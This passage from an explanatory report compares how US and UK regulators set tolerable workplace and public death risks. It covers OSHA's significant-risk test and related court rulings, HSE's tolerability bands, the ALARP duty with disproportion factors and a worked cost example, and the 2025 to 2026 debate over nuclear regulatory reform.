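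The Court agreed with the government. It read "feasible" in its ordinary sense of "capable of being done", and held that Congress had placed workers' health above every consideration except whether protection was achievable. This ruled out Powell's proposed cost test. OSHA may not weigh costs against benefits when it sets a limit on a toxic substance, although cost still matters if it would threaten the survival of an industry.

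The two rulings together give OSHA a procedure. For example, a solvent might have a limit of 20 parts per million, at which 8 in 1,000 workers would die from exposure over 45 years. That risk is above the benchmark of 1 in 1,000, so OSHA may act. On a straight-line model, the risk falls to the benchmark at 2.5 parts per million. If companies can achieve only 5, OSHA sets the limit there, and 2 in 1,000 workers still die. If they can easily achieve 1, OSHA may struggle to justify a limit below 2.5. If the original risk had been 1 in 100,000, OSHA might have been unable to require even a cheap, simple control, because the risk would probably have failed the significance test.

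In practice, OSHA has usually stopped reducing the risk well before it became insignificant, because further reduction was not feasible. The table gives OSHA's estimates of deaths from the main disease it considered, assuming 45 years of exposure at each limit.

| Standard | Change in limit | Deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit | Deaths per 1,000 workers at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
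| Asbestos, 1986 (cancer) | 2 to 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre | 64 | 6.7 |
| Benzene, 1987 (leukaemia) | 10 to 1 parts per million | 95 | 10 |
| Hexavalent chromium, 2006 (lung cancer) | 52 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre | 101 to 351 | 10 to 45 |
| Silica, 2016 (silicosis and other non-cancer lung disease) | About 100 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre | 85 | 44 |

Every old limit carried a risk at least 64 times the benchmark, and every new one carried a risk at least six times it. The silica figure of 44 in 1,000 is the same as the total risk that a British worker would accumulate over 45 years at HSE's upper limit, and it excludes lung cancer, which silica also causes. (The old silica limit in the table applied to general industry. Builders could breathe more than twice as much.)

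These are the risks at the legal exposure limit, and most workers breathe less than that. Even so, the table shows that one in 1,000 is not the level of safety American workplaces must meet. OSHA uses the figure to help decide whether it may regulate a hazard, and how strict the limit can be depends on what industry can achieve.

### The attempt to update 428 limits at once

OSHA adopted most of its chemical limits in 1971 from lists compiled in the 1960s. In 1989 it tried to modernise them in a single rule covering 428 substances. The rule lowered 212 limits, set 164 for the first time and left 52 unchanged. To save time, OSHA grouped the substances by the type of harm they caused.

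The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). The judges accepted that OSHA could consider many chemicals in one proceeding, but held that it had to support each limit with its own evidence. OSHA had generally described the harm each substance could cause without estimating how likely that harm was at the existing limit. It had also applied safety factors without explaining their size, and assessed feasibility for broad economic sectors rather than for each affected industry.

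The ruling followed from the Benzene decision, since a finding that chemicals in general are dangerous does not show that workers face a significant risk from any one of them. But the ruling made updating the list very expensive, and OSHA returned to the 1971 limits. Most remain in force, and OSHA has since replaced the others through separate rules. A limit could become very outdated before it was replaced. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) lowered the legal limit for butadiene, a carcinogen used in making synthetic rubber, from 1,000 parts per million to 1.

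### Whether the test paralysed rulemaking

*The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, an early law journal comment on the decision, called it confusing and a major setback for OSHA.

Benzene offers the clearest evidence of harm from delay. OSHA issued a limit of 1 part per million in 1978 and, after years of litigation and further study, issued the same limit in 1987 with a different justification. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimated that exposures above 1 part per million during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. Other diseases would probably add to the total.

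The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, which supports Marshall's warning about how uncertain such estimates are. The study also counted about 370 workers exposed above even the old limit of 10 parts per million. Better enforcement might have protected them without a new rule. OSHA took seven years to issue a new rule, although the Court's 1980 decision did not forbid it to try again promptly.

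GAO reported in 2012 that significant standards issued since 1981 had taken OSHA more than seven years on average, and 19 years in the slowest case. It attributed the delays to shifting priorities, a growing list of procedural requirements and the high standard of proof that courts apply. OSHA put silica on its agenda in 1997 and issued the final rule 19 years later.

The argument for the test is that it makes OSHA estimate how dangerous a substance is before imposing large costs. OSHA's explanation of its 1978 benzene rule did not show whether the rule would save two lives every six years or several hundred. By 1987 the agency had an estimate that others could check, and the rule it issued that year survived. The test should also discourage a small agency from spending time on negligible hazards, although OSHA could set such priorities without a court requiring it.

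The threshold itself has not been much of an obstacle for the substances in the table, which all exceeded it many times over. The difficulty is in proving the risk separately for every chemical and then proving feasibility industry by industry. The Benzene decision led to the first requirement, and the 1992 ruling made it much harder to meet by preventing OSHA from relying on general findings for groups of similar chemicals. OSHA has completed rules on asbestos, chromium and silica, so "paralysed" is too strong a word for the agency as a whole, though it fairly describes what happened to the hundreds of older limits that OSHA has never managed to replace.

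### OSHA's rules and the courts in 2026

Some of OSHA's recent rulemaking would relax existing requirements. In July 2025 it proposed changes to its respirator rules. One would end compulsory medical evaluations for people who use N95 masks or loose-fitting powered respirators, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection in Transition* (2026). The United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers (UE), a union that opposes the changes, noted in *Respiratory Protections for Workers Under Threat* (2026) that public comment closed in October and that OSHA could implement them in 2027. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026) reported that OSHA's proposed heat rule was still unfinished that month.

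Mines have their own regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which adopted the 50-microgram silica limit in 2024. In November 2026 it proposed changes to the rule's medical surveillance and exposure monitoring but kept the limit, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). Stevens had recommended medical surveillance as a safeguard in case a limit proved too high.

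Courts have become less willing to accept OSHA's view of its own powers. *How a refinery fire ended a 25-year-old national mental health rule* (Guillén, 2026) describes a dispute over a $691 fine that OSHA imposed on Exxon Mobil for failing to record a worker's post-traumatic stress disorder after a fire in Texas. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that "illnesses" in the 1970 Act meant only physical ones, and struck down the rule that required employers to record mental illnesses. The judges said the rule might have survived under the old *Chevron* doctrine. The significant-risk test does not depend on that doctrine, because the Supreme Court itself interpreted the Act in 1980, but OSHA can expect less deference on terms the Court has not yet defined.

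Allstates, an industrial contractor, also revived Rehnquist's constitutional objection, arguing that Congress had given OSHA lawmaking power by letting it set any safety standard it considered "reasonably necessary or appropriate". The Sixth Circuit rejected the claim in 2023, in an opinion reprinted in the *Allstates Cert Petition Appendix* (2024). The court held that the Act contained an "intelligible principle", which is all the Supreme Court requires of such laws. The Regulatory Review explained that Judge John Nalbandian dissented because he thought the Act gave the Secretary of Labor "nearly unfettered discretion".

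The Supreme Court declined to hear *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* in July 2024. In his dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas (2024) wrote that the Act might be the broadest delegation of power to an agency in federal law. He did not discuss the significant-risk requirement, the most obvious limit on that power. The requirement weakens his objection because OSHA can regulate only significant risks, but the agency still chooses the number that makes a risk significant.

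Thomas counted at least five justices who had shown interest in reconsidering the Court's approach. The Court has not yet done so, and in June 2026 it turned down another opportunity, in a case about refrigerants (Law360, *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*). In December 2025 a produce trade group filed *Texas International Produce Association v. OSHA* (2025), arguing that Congress never explained what makes a safety standard "reasonably necessary" or "appropriate". Stevens adopted the significant-risk test partly to save the Act from that objection. If a court now accepted it, Congress might have to decide itself how much risk a worker should bear.

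## How the UK bands were set

Britain's risk bands began as a response to the 1980s public inquiry into plans for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. The law already required companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but it gave no figure for how much risk was too much. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, asked HSE in his 1986 report for published guidance on how much risk a nuclear power station could tolerably impose, both on individual workers and members of the public and on society as a whole. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety.

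Until then, HSE recalled, the size of industrial risks had been largely a matter for experts. Many experts thought the figures were too difficult for the public, and others said that discussing the figures would only provoke objections. *Il/legitimate risks?* (Almond and Esbester, 2016) describes the change as part of a wider shift. For decades employers, trade unions and the government had settled safety policy among themselves. In the 1980s the unions lost members, and Chernobyl and a series of British disasters made the public harder to ignore. A union adviser remembered HSE's Director General telling him that worker safety was "a dead volcano" and that public safety was the live one.

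HSE published its answer, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in February 1988. John Rimington, the Director General, chaired the working group and wrote most of the text. A second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes into a proposed station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, then examined the figures closely. HSE revised the document in 1992 to take account of Barnes's findings and public comments.

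### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

HSE needed to get away from the idea that things were either safe or not safe, as its official Holmes explained in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, so it distinguished between accepting a risk and tolerating it. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". They tolerate a risk if they will live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and still expect it to be reduced further where possible. Most people accept the risk of lightning, which HSE put at 1 in 10 million a year. Someone who lives beside a chemical works that employs half the town may tolerate the risk of an explosion without accepting it.

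HSE therefore does not consider a tolerable risk satisfactory. It left Parliament and the public to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power were worth its risks. HSE's job was to say which risks were too high for any ordinary benefit to justify, and to make companies reduce the rest.

### The risks people already ran

To choose its figures, HSE looked at the risks that people in Britain were already running.

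| Annual risk of death | HSE's example |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk groups in risky industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the very safest parts of industry |
| 1 in 1 million | Gas fires and explosions at home |
| 1 in 10 million | Lightning |

HSE took its figures for sport, medical treatment and aircraft crashing into stadiums from a 1983 report by a risk assessment study group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The figure for climbing was one death in every 25,000 hours. At that rate, someone who climbs for five hours every weekend, or 260 hours a year, has an annual risk of about 1 in 100. The death rate dated from 1961, and HSE noted that better equipment had made it out of date for everyone except solo climbers.

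Hartford reported in *Tolerability of risk and ALARP*, which draws heavily on Rimington's advice, that the 1983 study "significantly influenced" HSE's conclusions about how much risk the public might tolerate. The study dealt mainly with numerical risk. According to The Independent, the Royal Society's later update also began to look at how the public perceives risk.

Hartford wrote that Rimington's group began with the risks people actually accept, "even if unknowingly". But a person who does not know about a risk has not agreed to it, and a miner who knows the danger may have no other job to go to. Layfield had wanted the figures to be based on public opinion. HSE largely inferred that opinion from behaviour, though it published the figures for comment afterwards.

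### One in 1,000 for workers

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks in the most dangerous jobs. It judged that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. Coalface workers, roofers and offshore oil workers were among those near this level. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks difficult to estimate.

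Older industry figures support the estimate. *The quantitative measurement of process safety*, which Gibson wrote for the chemical company ICI before HSE had set any limits, listed 40 deaths for every 100 million hours worked in coal mining. At 2,500 hours a year, that is a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Construction workers, at 67 deaths, had a risk of about 1 in 600. Gibson's target for deaths caused by ICI's chemical processes was 2 per 100 million hours, or 1 in 20,000 a year. HSE's later limit was 20 times as high, although it was a maximum rather than a target.

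One in 1,000 is a large addition to a young person's risk. HSE put a 20-year-old man's chance of dying from any cause within a year at about 1 in 1,100, so a job at the limit would more than double it. The same job would raise a 60-year-old man's chance, which was 1 in 65, by about 6.5%.

Barnes suggested a stricter limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant. HSE thought this was useful for managers but unsuitable as a limit, because the average depends on who is counted. Suppose 100 workers at a power station each have a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 900 office staff have almost none. The average is about 1 in 10,000, half of Barnes's limit. If the company counts only the 100 workers, the average is 1 in 1,000, five times the limit.

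### One in 10,000 for the public, and less for new nuclear stations

HSE reasoned that the maximum tolerable risk to any member of the public from a single large plant must be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year. The usual reasons for the gap, which Gibson had given, are that employees have training and protective clothing and have chosen the job, while neighbours have the risk imposed on them. These reasons justify a lower limit for the public, but they do not show why it should be ten times lower.

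HSE then compared the result with other risks. It noted that 1 in 10,000 was, "as it happens", the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, and that the average risk of fatal cancer was 1 in 300. The traffic comparison shows that the limit was not far out of line with everyday risks, but HSE did not derive the limit from it.

Barnes had proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE took this as his condition for accepting the Hinkley Point station, not as a rule for all British industry. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. It chose this benchmark mainly because a new station could broadly achieve it and inspectors could measure it, rather than because of how much risk the public would tolerate.

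### One in a million as broadly acceptable

HSE set the lower boundary at a risk of death of 1 in a million a year. It wanted a risk so small that it would be unreasonable to consider spending more to reduce it, as long as existing precautions stayed in place. The chosen level was about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, and a hundredth of the risk from traffic. HSE did not call it negligible, but thought that a risk of this size, if it came with a benefit, "does not worry us or cause us to alter our ordinary behaviour".

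Gibson had already suggested something similar. He thought a risk of between 0.001 and 0.02 deaths per 100 million hours "ought to cause little public concern". For someone exposed all day, every day, that is between about 1 in 11 million and 1 in 570,000 a year. He considered the question far from settled, and ended by asking the engineers at his seminar how they should choose a figure.

All four of HSE's figures are powers of ten, which reflects how rough they are. The evidence was hardly precise enough to justify choosing a limit of 1 in 1,000 over one of 1 in 2,000.

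### The extension to all industries

Other regulators and industries soon began to use the bands. In 1999 HSE proposed applying them to every hazard it regulated and received more than 150 responses. No respondent identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties. HSE published the final version, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, in 2001 with the same three general boundaries.

The three bands cover every kind of hazard, but HSE set numerical boundaries only for the risk of death. Britain's legal limits for harmful substances in workplace air, for example, do not correspond to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Scientists often cannot say how likely a given exposure is to cause asthma or dermatitis, so HSE used other methods to set those limits.

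The numbers are only guidelines, and the upper limits seldom decide a case, partly because HSE derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. Public concern also tends to force action before anyone applies the limits. If a factory exposed 5,000 neighbours to a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year, it would kill one of them every two years on average, and people would demand its closure.

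Public concern can lead to strict rules even where the measured risk is low. In 1993 four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. Such activities had a good safety record, and the government normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. But it introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, because the public expected a very high standard of care for children.

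The figures apply to hypothetical people, such as a healthy worker who spends 40 hours a week near a chemical, so HSE has to check that real workers fit the description. If risk is proportional to exposure, someone who spends 60 hours a week near the chemical has one and a half times the estimated risk. There are also exceptions at the top of the scale. For example, firefighters may briefly run an otherwise unacceptable risk to save a life.

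The Netherlands has much stricter limits for the public than Britain. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* gives them as 1 in a million a year for new facilities and 1 in 100,000 for existing ones, compared with 1 in 10,000 for large British plants. The Dutch maximum for a new facility is the level at which HSE usually stops pressing for improvements. The two countries are closer on building homes near hazardous plants. HSE advises against most significant housing developments where the risk would exceed 1 in 100,000, raises no safety objection below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. It can be stricter about new housing because refusing permission costs much less than rebuilding a chemical works.

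### Where British jobs fall today

Most British jobs are well inside the tolerable band for accidents. HSE put the death rate in waste and recycling at 5.47 per 100,000 workers in the year to March 2026, or 1 in 18,300. That is about an eighteenth of the limit and 55 times the broadly acceptable level. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) puts the rate in construction at around five times the average for all industries over five years, so the construction rate is roughly 1 in 50,000.

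Work-related accidents also killed 104 members of the public that year, not counting patients and care users in England. That is an average risk of about 1 in 650,000 across the whole population, slightly above the broadly acceptable level. But HSE's figures for the public apply to one plant at a time, while this total covers every railway, farm, building site and other business in Great Britain.

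Some workers face higher risks than the average. The death rate among self-employed workers is about three times the rate among employees, and the rate among workers aged 65 and over is four times the rate for all ages. A small group doing the most dangerous work in a sector could face a risk much nearer the limit than the sector's average.

The risk of death from work is considerably higher when disease is included. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mostly to chemicals and dust, causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, around 100 times the number of workers killed in accidents. Dividing those deaths by today's workforce of about 34 million gives a risk of 1 in 2,600 a year. This is only a rough guide, because many of the victims have retired and some worked in conditions that no longer exist. But it suggests that work in the past was much closer to the limit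 than accident figures alone show.

### How companies misuse the bands

HSE wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, not to tell companies what to do. It was happy for companies to copy the approach if they allowed for this difference in purpose. The figures are not law, and companies at major hazard sites set their own targets. In practice, though, they usually have to show that their targets are at least as strict as HSE's.

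Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, who are safety consultants, argued in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018) that companies often get these targets wrong. They were most concerned about a method engineers use to decide whether a plant needs another automatic safety system. A target that is too lenient leaves the plant without enough protection, while one that is too strict makes the company pay for equipment it does not need.

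The individual limit does not change with the number of people in danger, because each person's risk is the same however many others share it. Some companies mistakenly divide the limit by the number of people, concluding that if 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit for each of ten people must be 1 in a million. A separate test deals with accidents that kill many people.

Companies also compare the risk from a single accident scenario with a limit meant for all the risks a person faces. Suppose an operator works among 20 hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them in a year. Each risk is a tenth of the limit for workers, but together they come to about 1 in 500, twice the limit. The opposite error is to treat the frequency of an accident as one person's risk. If an explosion happens once in 1,000 years and would kill whichever one of five operators was on duty,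 each operator's risk is 1 in 5,000 a year if they share the shifts equally.

Stanley and colleagues relied on their own experience and did not count how often these mistakes occur, but they cited a 2009 finding by HSE and its laboratory that companies generally justified such targets poorly. The errors show that even a limit as simple as 1 in 1,000 is easy to misapply. They come from using the numbers without their definitions, so they are not an argument against the limits.

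### Limits that have not tightened

HSE took its limits from the death rates of the time, and those rates have since fallen. Accidents killed 495 workers in 1981 and 126 in the latest year, but the limit for workers is still 1 in 1,000. Road deaths, which HSE used as the comparison for the public, have fallen from more than 5,000 a year when it wrote the document to 1,538 in 2025, a risk of about 1 in 44,000. A limit equal to today's road risk would be more than four times stricter than the current limit for the public. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses nuclear sites, nevertheless describes the tolerability of risk as "at the heart of our framework".

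According to Hartford, Rimington replied that the limit was never meant to be the main way of reducing risk. Below it, companies must keep looking for improvements and adopt any whose cost is justified, which creates what he called a "dynamic downward thrust". As technology gets better and cheaper, the risk falls even if the limit stays the same. HSE also adopted a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations in 1992, when it was clear that they could meet one.

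The fall in deaths is consistent with this reply but does not prove it, because Britain also moved from mining and heavy industry to office work. Farming fits the reply less well. The risk of a fatal accident in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was 1 in 12,984 in 1999/2000, and the latest figure is slightly higher, at 1 in 12,400. Single years vary and the categories may not match exactly, but there is no sign of a steady decline. Rimington's approach depends on a powerful and well-informed regulator that challenges companies, and it is difficult to see how HSE could do that on every small farm.

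Rimington also told Hartford that the approach suits "malleable" risks, which a company can keep reducing by changing its equipment or methods. Hartford, who worked for a Canadian electricity company that owns dams, pointed out that dams are not like this. They last for generations and are extremely expensive to strengthen, so few improvements will pass a test of reasonable cost. The upper limit may then be the main protection for people downstream, and it matters much more whether that limit is out of date.

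## What must be done between the limits

Wherever a risk falls in HSE's bands, the employer must reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which protects employees under section 2 and everyone else under section 3. Engineers and inspectors usually call the duty ALARP, which HSE treats as the same test. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a government review led by the economist John Fingleton, explained that ALARP is law, while the bands are policy that HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use when they apply it (Fingleton, 2025).

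A company can therefore break the law even when the risk is far below the upper limit. A machine that gives its operator a 1 in 50,000 chance of death each year is well inside the tolerable band, but the employer still commits an offence by not fitting a £200 guard that would remove most of the risk. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. American law puts the burden of proof on the regulator, since OSHA must show that a risk is significant before it can limit a chemical.

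### The test from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*

The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". The usual meaning comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Edwards, a miner, died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed on him. Mine owners had to make roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine. The court ruled against the Board because it had not shown that the cost of securing the roadway where Edwards died outweighed the danger.

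Lord Justice Asquith described the test as weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave the risk alone only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it, so a precaution is still compulsory when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk. The owner must do this weighing before an accident happens.

Regulators have since specified what to count when weighing risk against sacrifice. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for its inspectors, tells them to ignore whether a company can afford a precaution, so a struggling firm has to meet the same standard as a rich one. Only the company's own sacrifice counts, not the inconvenience to the site next door. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, subtracts savings from the sacrifice. If a £100,000 valve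 saves £30,000 in repairs, it counts as a £70,000 sacrifice. Any new dangers a precaution creates also count. Replacing a large chemical tank with drums, for example, makes the neighbours safer but exposes the workers who change the drums.

### Good practice first, calculation second

Employers seldom have to do this weighing from scratch. Inspectors begin with "relevant good practice", meaning precautions that normally satisfy the duty in similar circumstances. ONR ranks sources of good practice by how much weight a court would probably give them. Formally approved codes of practice come first, then regulators' published guidance, then technical standards and other written sources, and finally the unwritten customs of an industry. ONR tells inspectors not to demand the best precautions anyone has devised.

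An employer that follows up-to-date good practice covering the whole risk does not need to calculate anything. Calculation becomes useful when good practice does not fully cover the risk, as can happen with a new reactor design, or with a chemical plant whose industry guidance contains little about the danger to neighbours. The company then has to ask what more it could do and why it should not do it. An old plant need not always match a new one, because adding equipment later usually costs more. But if several further precautions are reasonably practicable, the company must adopt them all, and it cannot choose a much cheaper option that protects people less.

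An employer measures disproportion by dividing the cost of a precaution by the money value of the deaths it would prevent. If a precaution costs £6 million and its benefit is worth £2 million, the ratio is 3. The employer may refuse the precaution only if the ratio exceeds a limit called the disproportion factor. HSE told its inspectors to use a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable level, and at least 10 at the upper limit. Above the upper limit, the employer must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. The factors are working figures, not law, but Fingleton found that the nuclear industry still used 1 at the bottom of the range and 10 at the top.

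One reason for a factor above 1 is that risk estimates are poor. HSE warned that the calculated frequency of an accident could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a ratio of 2 may be no different from a ratio of 1. The rising scale also favours the people in most danger. A precaution that saves one life among 50 workers near the upper limit can justify five or ten times as much spending as one that saves a life among 50,000 workers near the lower limit. An employer who wanted to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget would treat the two alike. The scale makes sense only if a high risk to one person is worse than the same total risk spread over many people.

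### A worked example

Suppose that 50 workers each have a 1 in 5,000 annual risk of death, and that new equipment lasting 20 years would lower it to 1 in 20,000.

Without the equipment, the expected number of deaths is 50 × 20 × 0.0002 = 0.2.

With the equipment, it is 50 × 20 × 0.00005 = 0.05.

The equipment therefore prevents 0.15 deaths, or about one death for every seven workplaces that install it.

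The next step is to put a monetary value on preventing those deaths. Fingleton described £300,000 as one sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life, which implies an official figure of about £1.8 million. HSE's figure for 2008 was £1.65 million. At £1.8 million, preventing 0.15 deaths is worth £270,000, before discounting future benefits and without counting injuries.

| Disproportion factor | Most the employer must spend | Equivalent spending per death prevented |
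|---|---|---|
| 1 | £270,000 | £1.8 million |
| 2 | £540,000 | £3.6 million |
| 10 | £2.7 million | £18 million |

If the equipment costs £1 million, its cost is 3.7 times its benefit. The employer must buy it if the factor is 10 but may refuse if the factor is 2.

HSE never settled which factor applies to a risk like this one, a fifth of the upper limit. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for major chemical sites and has also withdrawn, HSE admitted that how the factor rises with risk was "still unclear". If the factor rises from 1 to 10 in proportion to the risk, it is about 2.8 here, and the employer must spend up to about £750,000. If it rises by an equal amount with each tenfold increase in risk, it is about 7.9, and the employer must spend up to £2.1 million. Both methods are reasonable, but only the second would require the employer to buy the £1 million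 equipment.

The employer still has a duty to reduce risk after installing the equipment, but the most it could have to spend is lower. Removing the remaining risk of 1 in 20,000 would prevent only 0.05 deaths, a benefit valued at £90,000. At a factor of 2, the employer would have to pay for a second improvement only if it cost £180,000 or less.

### The duty below the lower limit

The duty still applies in the broadly acceptable band. HSE assumed that a company following good practice there would not have to do more, but said the company should at least consider any "obvious and cheap measures". ONR likewise stops pressing nuclear operators to do more once they reach its lower benchmark, though their legal duty continues.

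For a small group, the duty requires very little at this level. If 50 workers each have a risk of 1 in a million a year, the expected number of deaths over 20 years is 0.001. Eliminating the risk would be worth £1,800, so even at a factor of 2 the employer would not have to spend more than £3,600. The sum is much larger if many people share the risk. Among a million neighbours, the same individual risk means one expected death a year, and preventing it would be worth £1.8 million annually.

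Fingleton proposed to reverse the presumption for nuclear sites. Ministers would direct ONR to treat any risk in the broadly acceptable band as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. A company could then usually stop reducing risk once it reached the lower limit.

### Whether the duty has become a ratchet

The British government set up Fingleton's taskforce in 2025 to find out why nuclear projects were so slow and expensive. Its final report that November made 47 recommendations. Fingleton thought ALARP could work very well if people applied it sensibly, but argued that in the nuclear industry it had led to a "ratcheting up of standards" with no clear link to any increase in risk.

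As he described the problem, a new plant includes an extra safety feature, perhaps because it was cheap to add to that design. Inspectors and designers then come to see the feature as good practice and expect it at the next plant, where it may cost far more. Nobody has to show that it is worth the money there, because good practice comes before any such calculation. Companies could object, but many believe adding the feature will cost less than arguing with the regulator.

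His best example is a Japanese reactor design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Its spent fuel pool was on an upper floor, which is normal for reactors of that type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a rule from Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, that nobody should lift fuel more than 30 centimetres. One suggested solution was a ramp that would have needed a building 230 metres long. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense. The designers also added air filters whose benefit was about one ten-thousandth of the legal radiation limit.

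Rimington's "dynamic downward thrust" on risk depended on each new step being worth its cost. Fingleton complains that this check often does not happen, and the regulators' own guidance partly supports him. ONR tells inspectors that companies may depart from good practice, but also that it will not usually accept less protection than good practice provides. HSE said that relaxing a precaution would be "exceptional".

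The evidence is weaker on how common the problem is. Fingleton's case studies are hard to check because he left out references so that people could speak openly. ONR has pointed to its 2024 survey, in which 72% of stakeholders agreed that it acts proportionately, but that survey had only 150 responses and measured opinions rather than costs. Companies also seem able to succeed when they object. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility.

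These cases reflect how people apply the duty more than the legal test itself. The fuel pool eventually passed that test, and filters with almost no benefit would probably have failed it if anyone had done the calculation. Fingleton found that most ALARP assessments in the industry rely on qualitative arguments, and he wanted companies to compare costs and benefits more often, which they could do without a change in the law.

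### Recommendation 8

Fingleton nevertheless wanted to change the test. He argued that the case law was inconsistent, because an earlier judgment had asked only whether the precautions were "disproportionate", without the word "gross". In *Baker v. Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about workers who had lost hearing in knitting factories, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on an Act that required employers only to do what was reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts, and ONR still uses the *Edwards* test.

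Recommendation 8 would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. An employer or court would consider:

- the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the precaution
- any relevant government or regulatory guidance
- whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity

The last consideration departs most from ALARP, which does not explicitly count the wider benefits of an activity, such as low-carbon electricity. Counting them would let a company argue that a precaution was unreasonable because it would stop a power station being built.

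Fingleton did not propose a disproportion factor. If "proportionate" meant that the cost should not exceed the benefit, the most the employer in the worked example would have to spend would be £270,000, instead of between £540,000 and £2.7 million. If it meant something looser, the result would depend on how a court weighed everything on the list, which may be no easier to predict than the meaning of "gross".

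The 1974 Act covers almost every British workplace, so the change could reach far beyond nuclear power. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed that prospect. His law firm, Burges Salmon, had submitted to the taskforce a test he described as "substantively identical" to Recommendation 8.

### The government's promise and its critics

The UK government issued a milder document in the same week as the review, which it had agreed with the industry and regulators. *Ways of Working* (2025) added no legal requirements, but reminded them that ALARP does not mean eliminating risk at any cost. It also suggested that companies need less evidence when a risk is hard to distinguish from those of everyday life.

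In March 2026, ministers promised in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define gross disproportion in law for nuclear employers. They planned to consult industry and trade unions by the summer and finalise the change before the end of the year. The proposal was narrower than Recommendation 8, since it would apply only to the nuclear industry and might keep the word "gross". A definition might help, since the paper's own summary reversed the test, making it whether the benefit of a precaution was grossly disproportionate to its cost.

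The government also promised that the change would not reduce protection for workers or the public. It could keep that promise by writing the existing factors into law, which would make the test clearer but save little money. A lower factor would save more, but only by letting companies skip some precautions they must now take, such as the £1 million equipment in the example.

Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers were sceptical of the whole programme. In *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), they accepted that the present system causes delay and uncertainty, but warned that "reframing caution as inefficiency" could change the standard by which regulators judge what is proportionate. They also thought that ministers' pressure to build faster could threaten regulators' independence, and that opponents might challenge decisions in court if speed seemed to have come before safety.

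Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, drew on more than 30 years of work on control systems when he commented on the taskforce's interim report. He agreed with some of its criticisms but wrote that deciding what is proportionate "is not an easy job". He had seen regulators reject a design that let a less critical system alter the behaviour of a more critical one. Such an error may be cheap to fix on paper, and its contribution to accident risk is very hard to calculate, so a test based mainly on cost-benefit figures might miss it. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex went further in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), arguing that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and play down the safety risks.

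The promised definition does not appear to have become law by the start of December 2026. An expert panel on tolerable risk was due to report in June, but ONR (2026) was still waiting for its findings in late July. In September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The government's work on defining risk was more than 90 days late. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the target for the whole overhaul.

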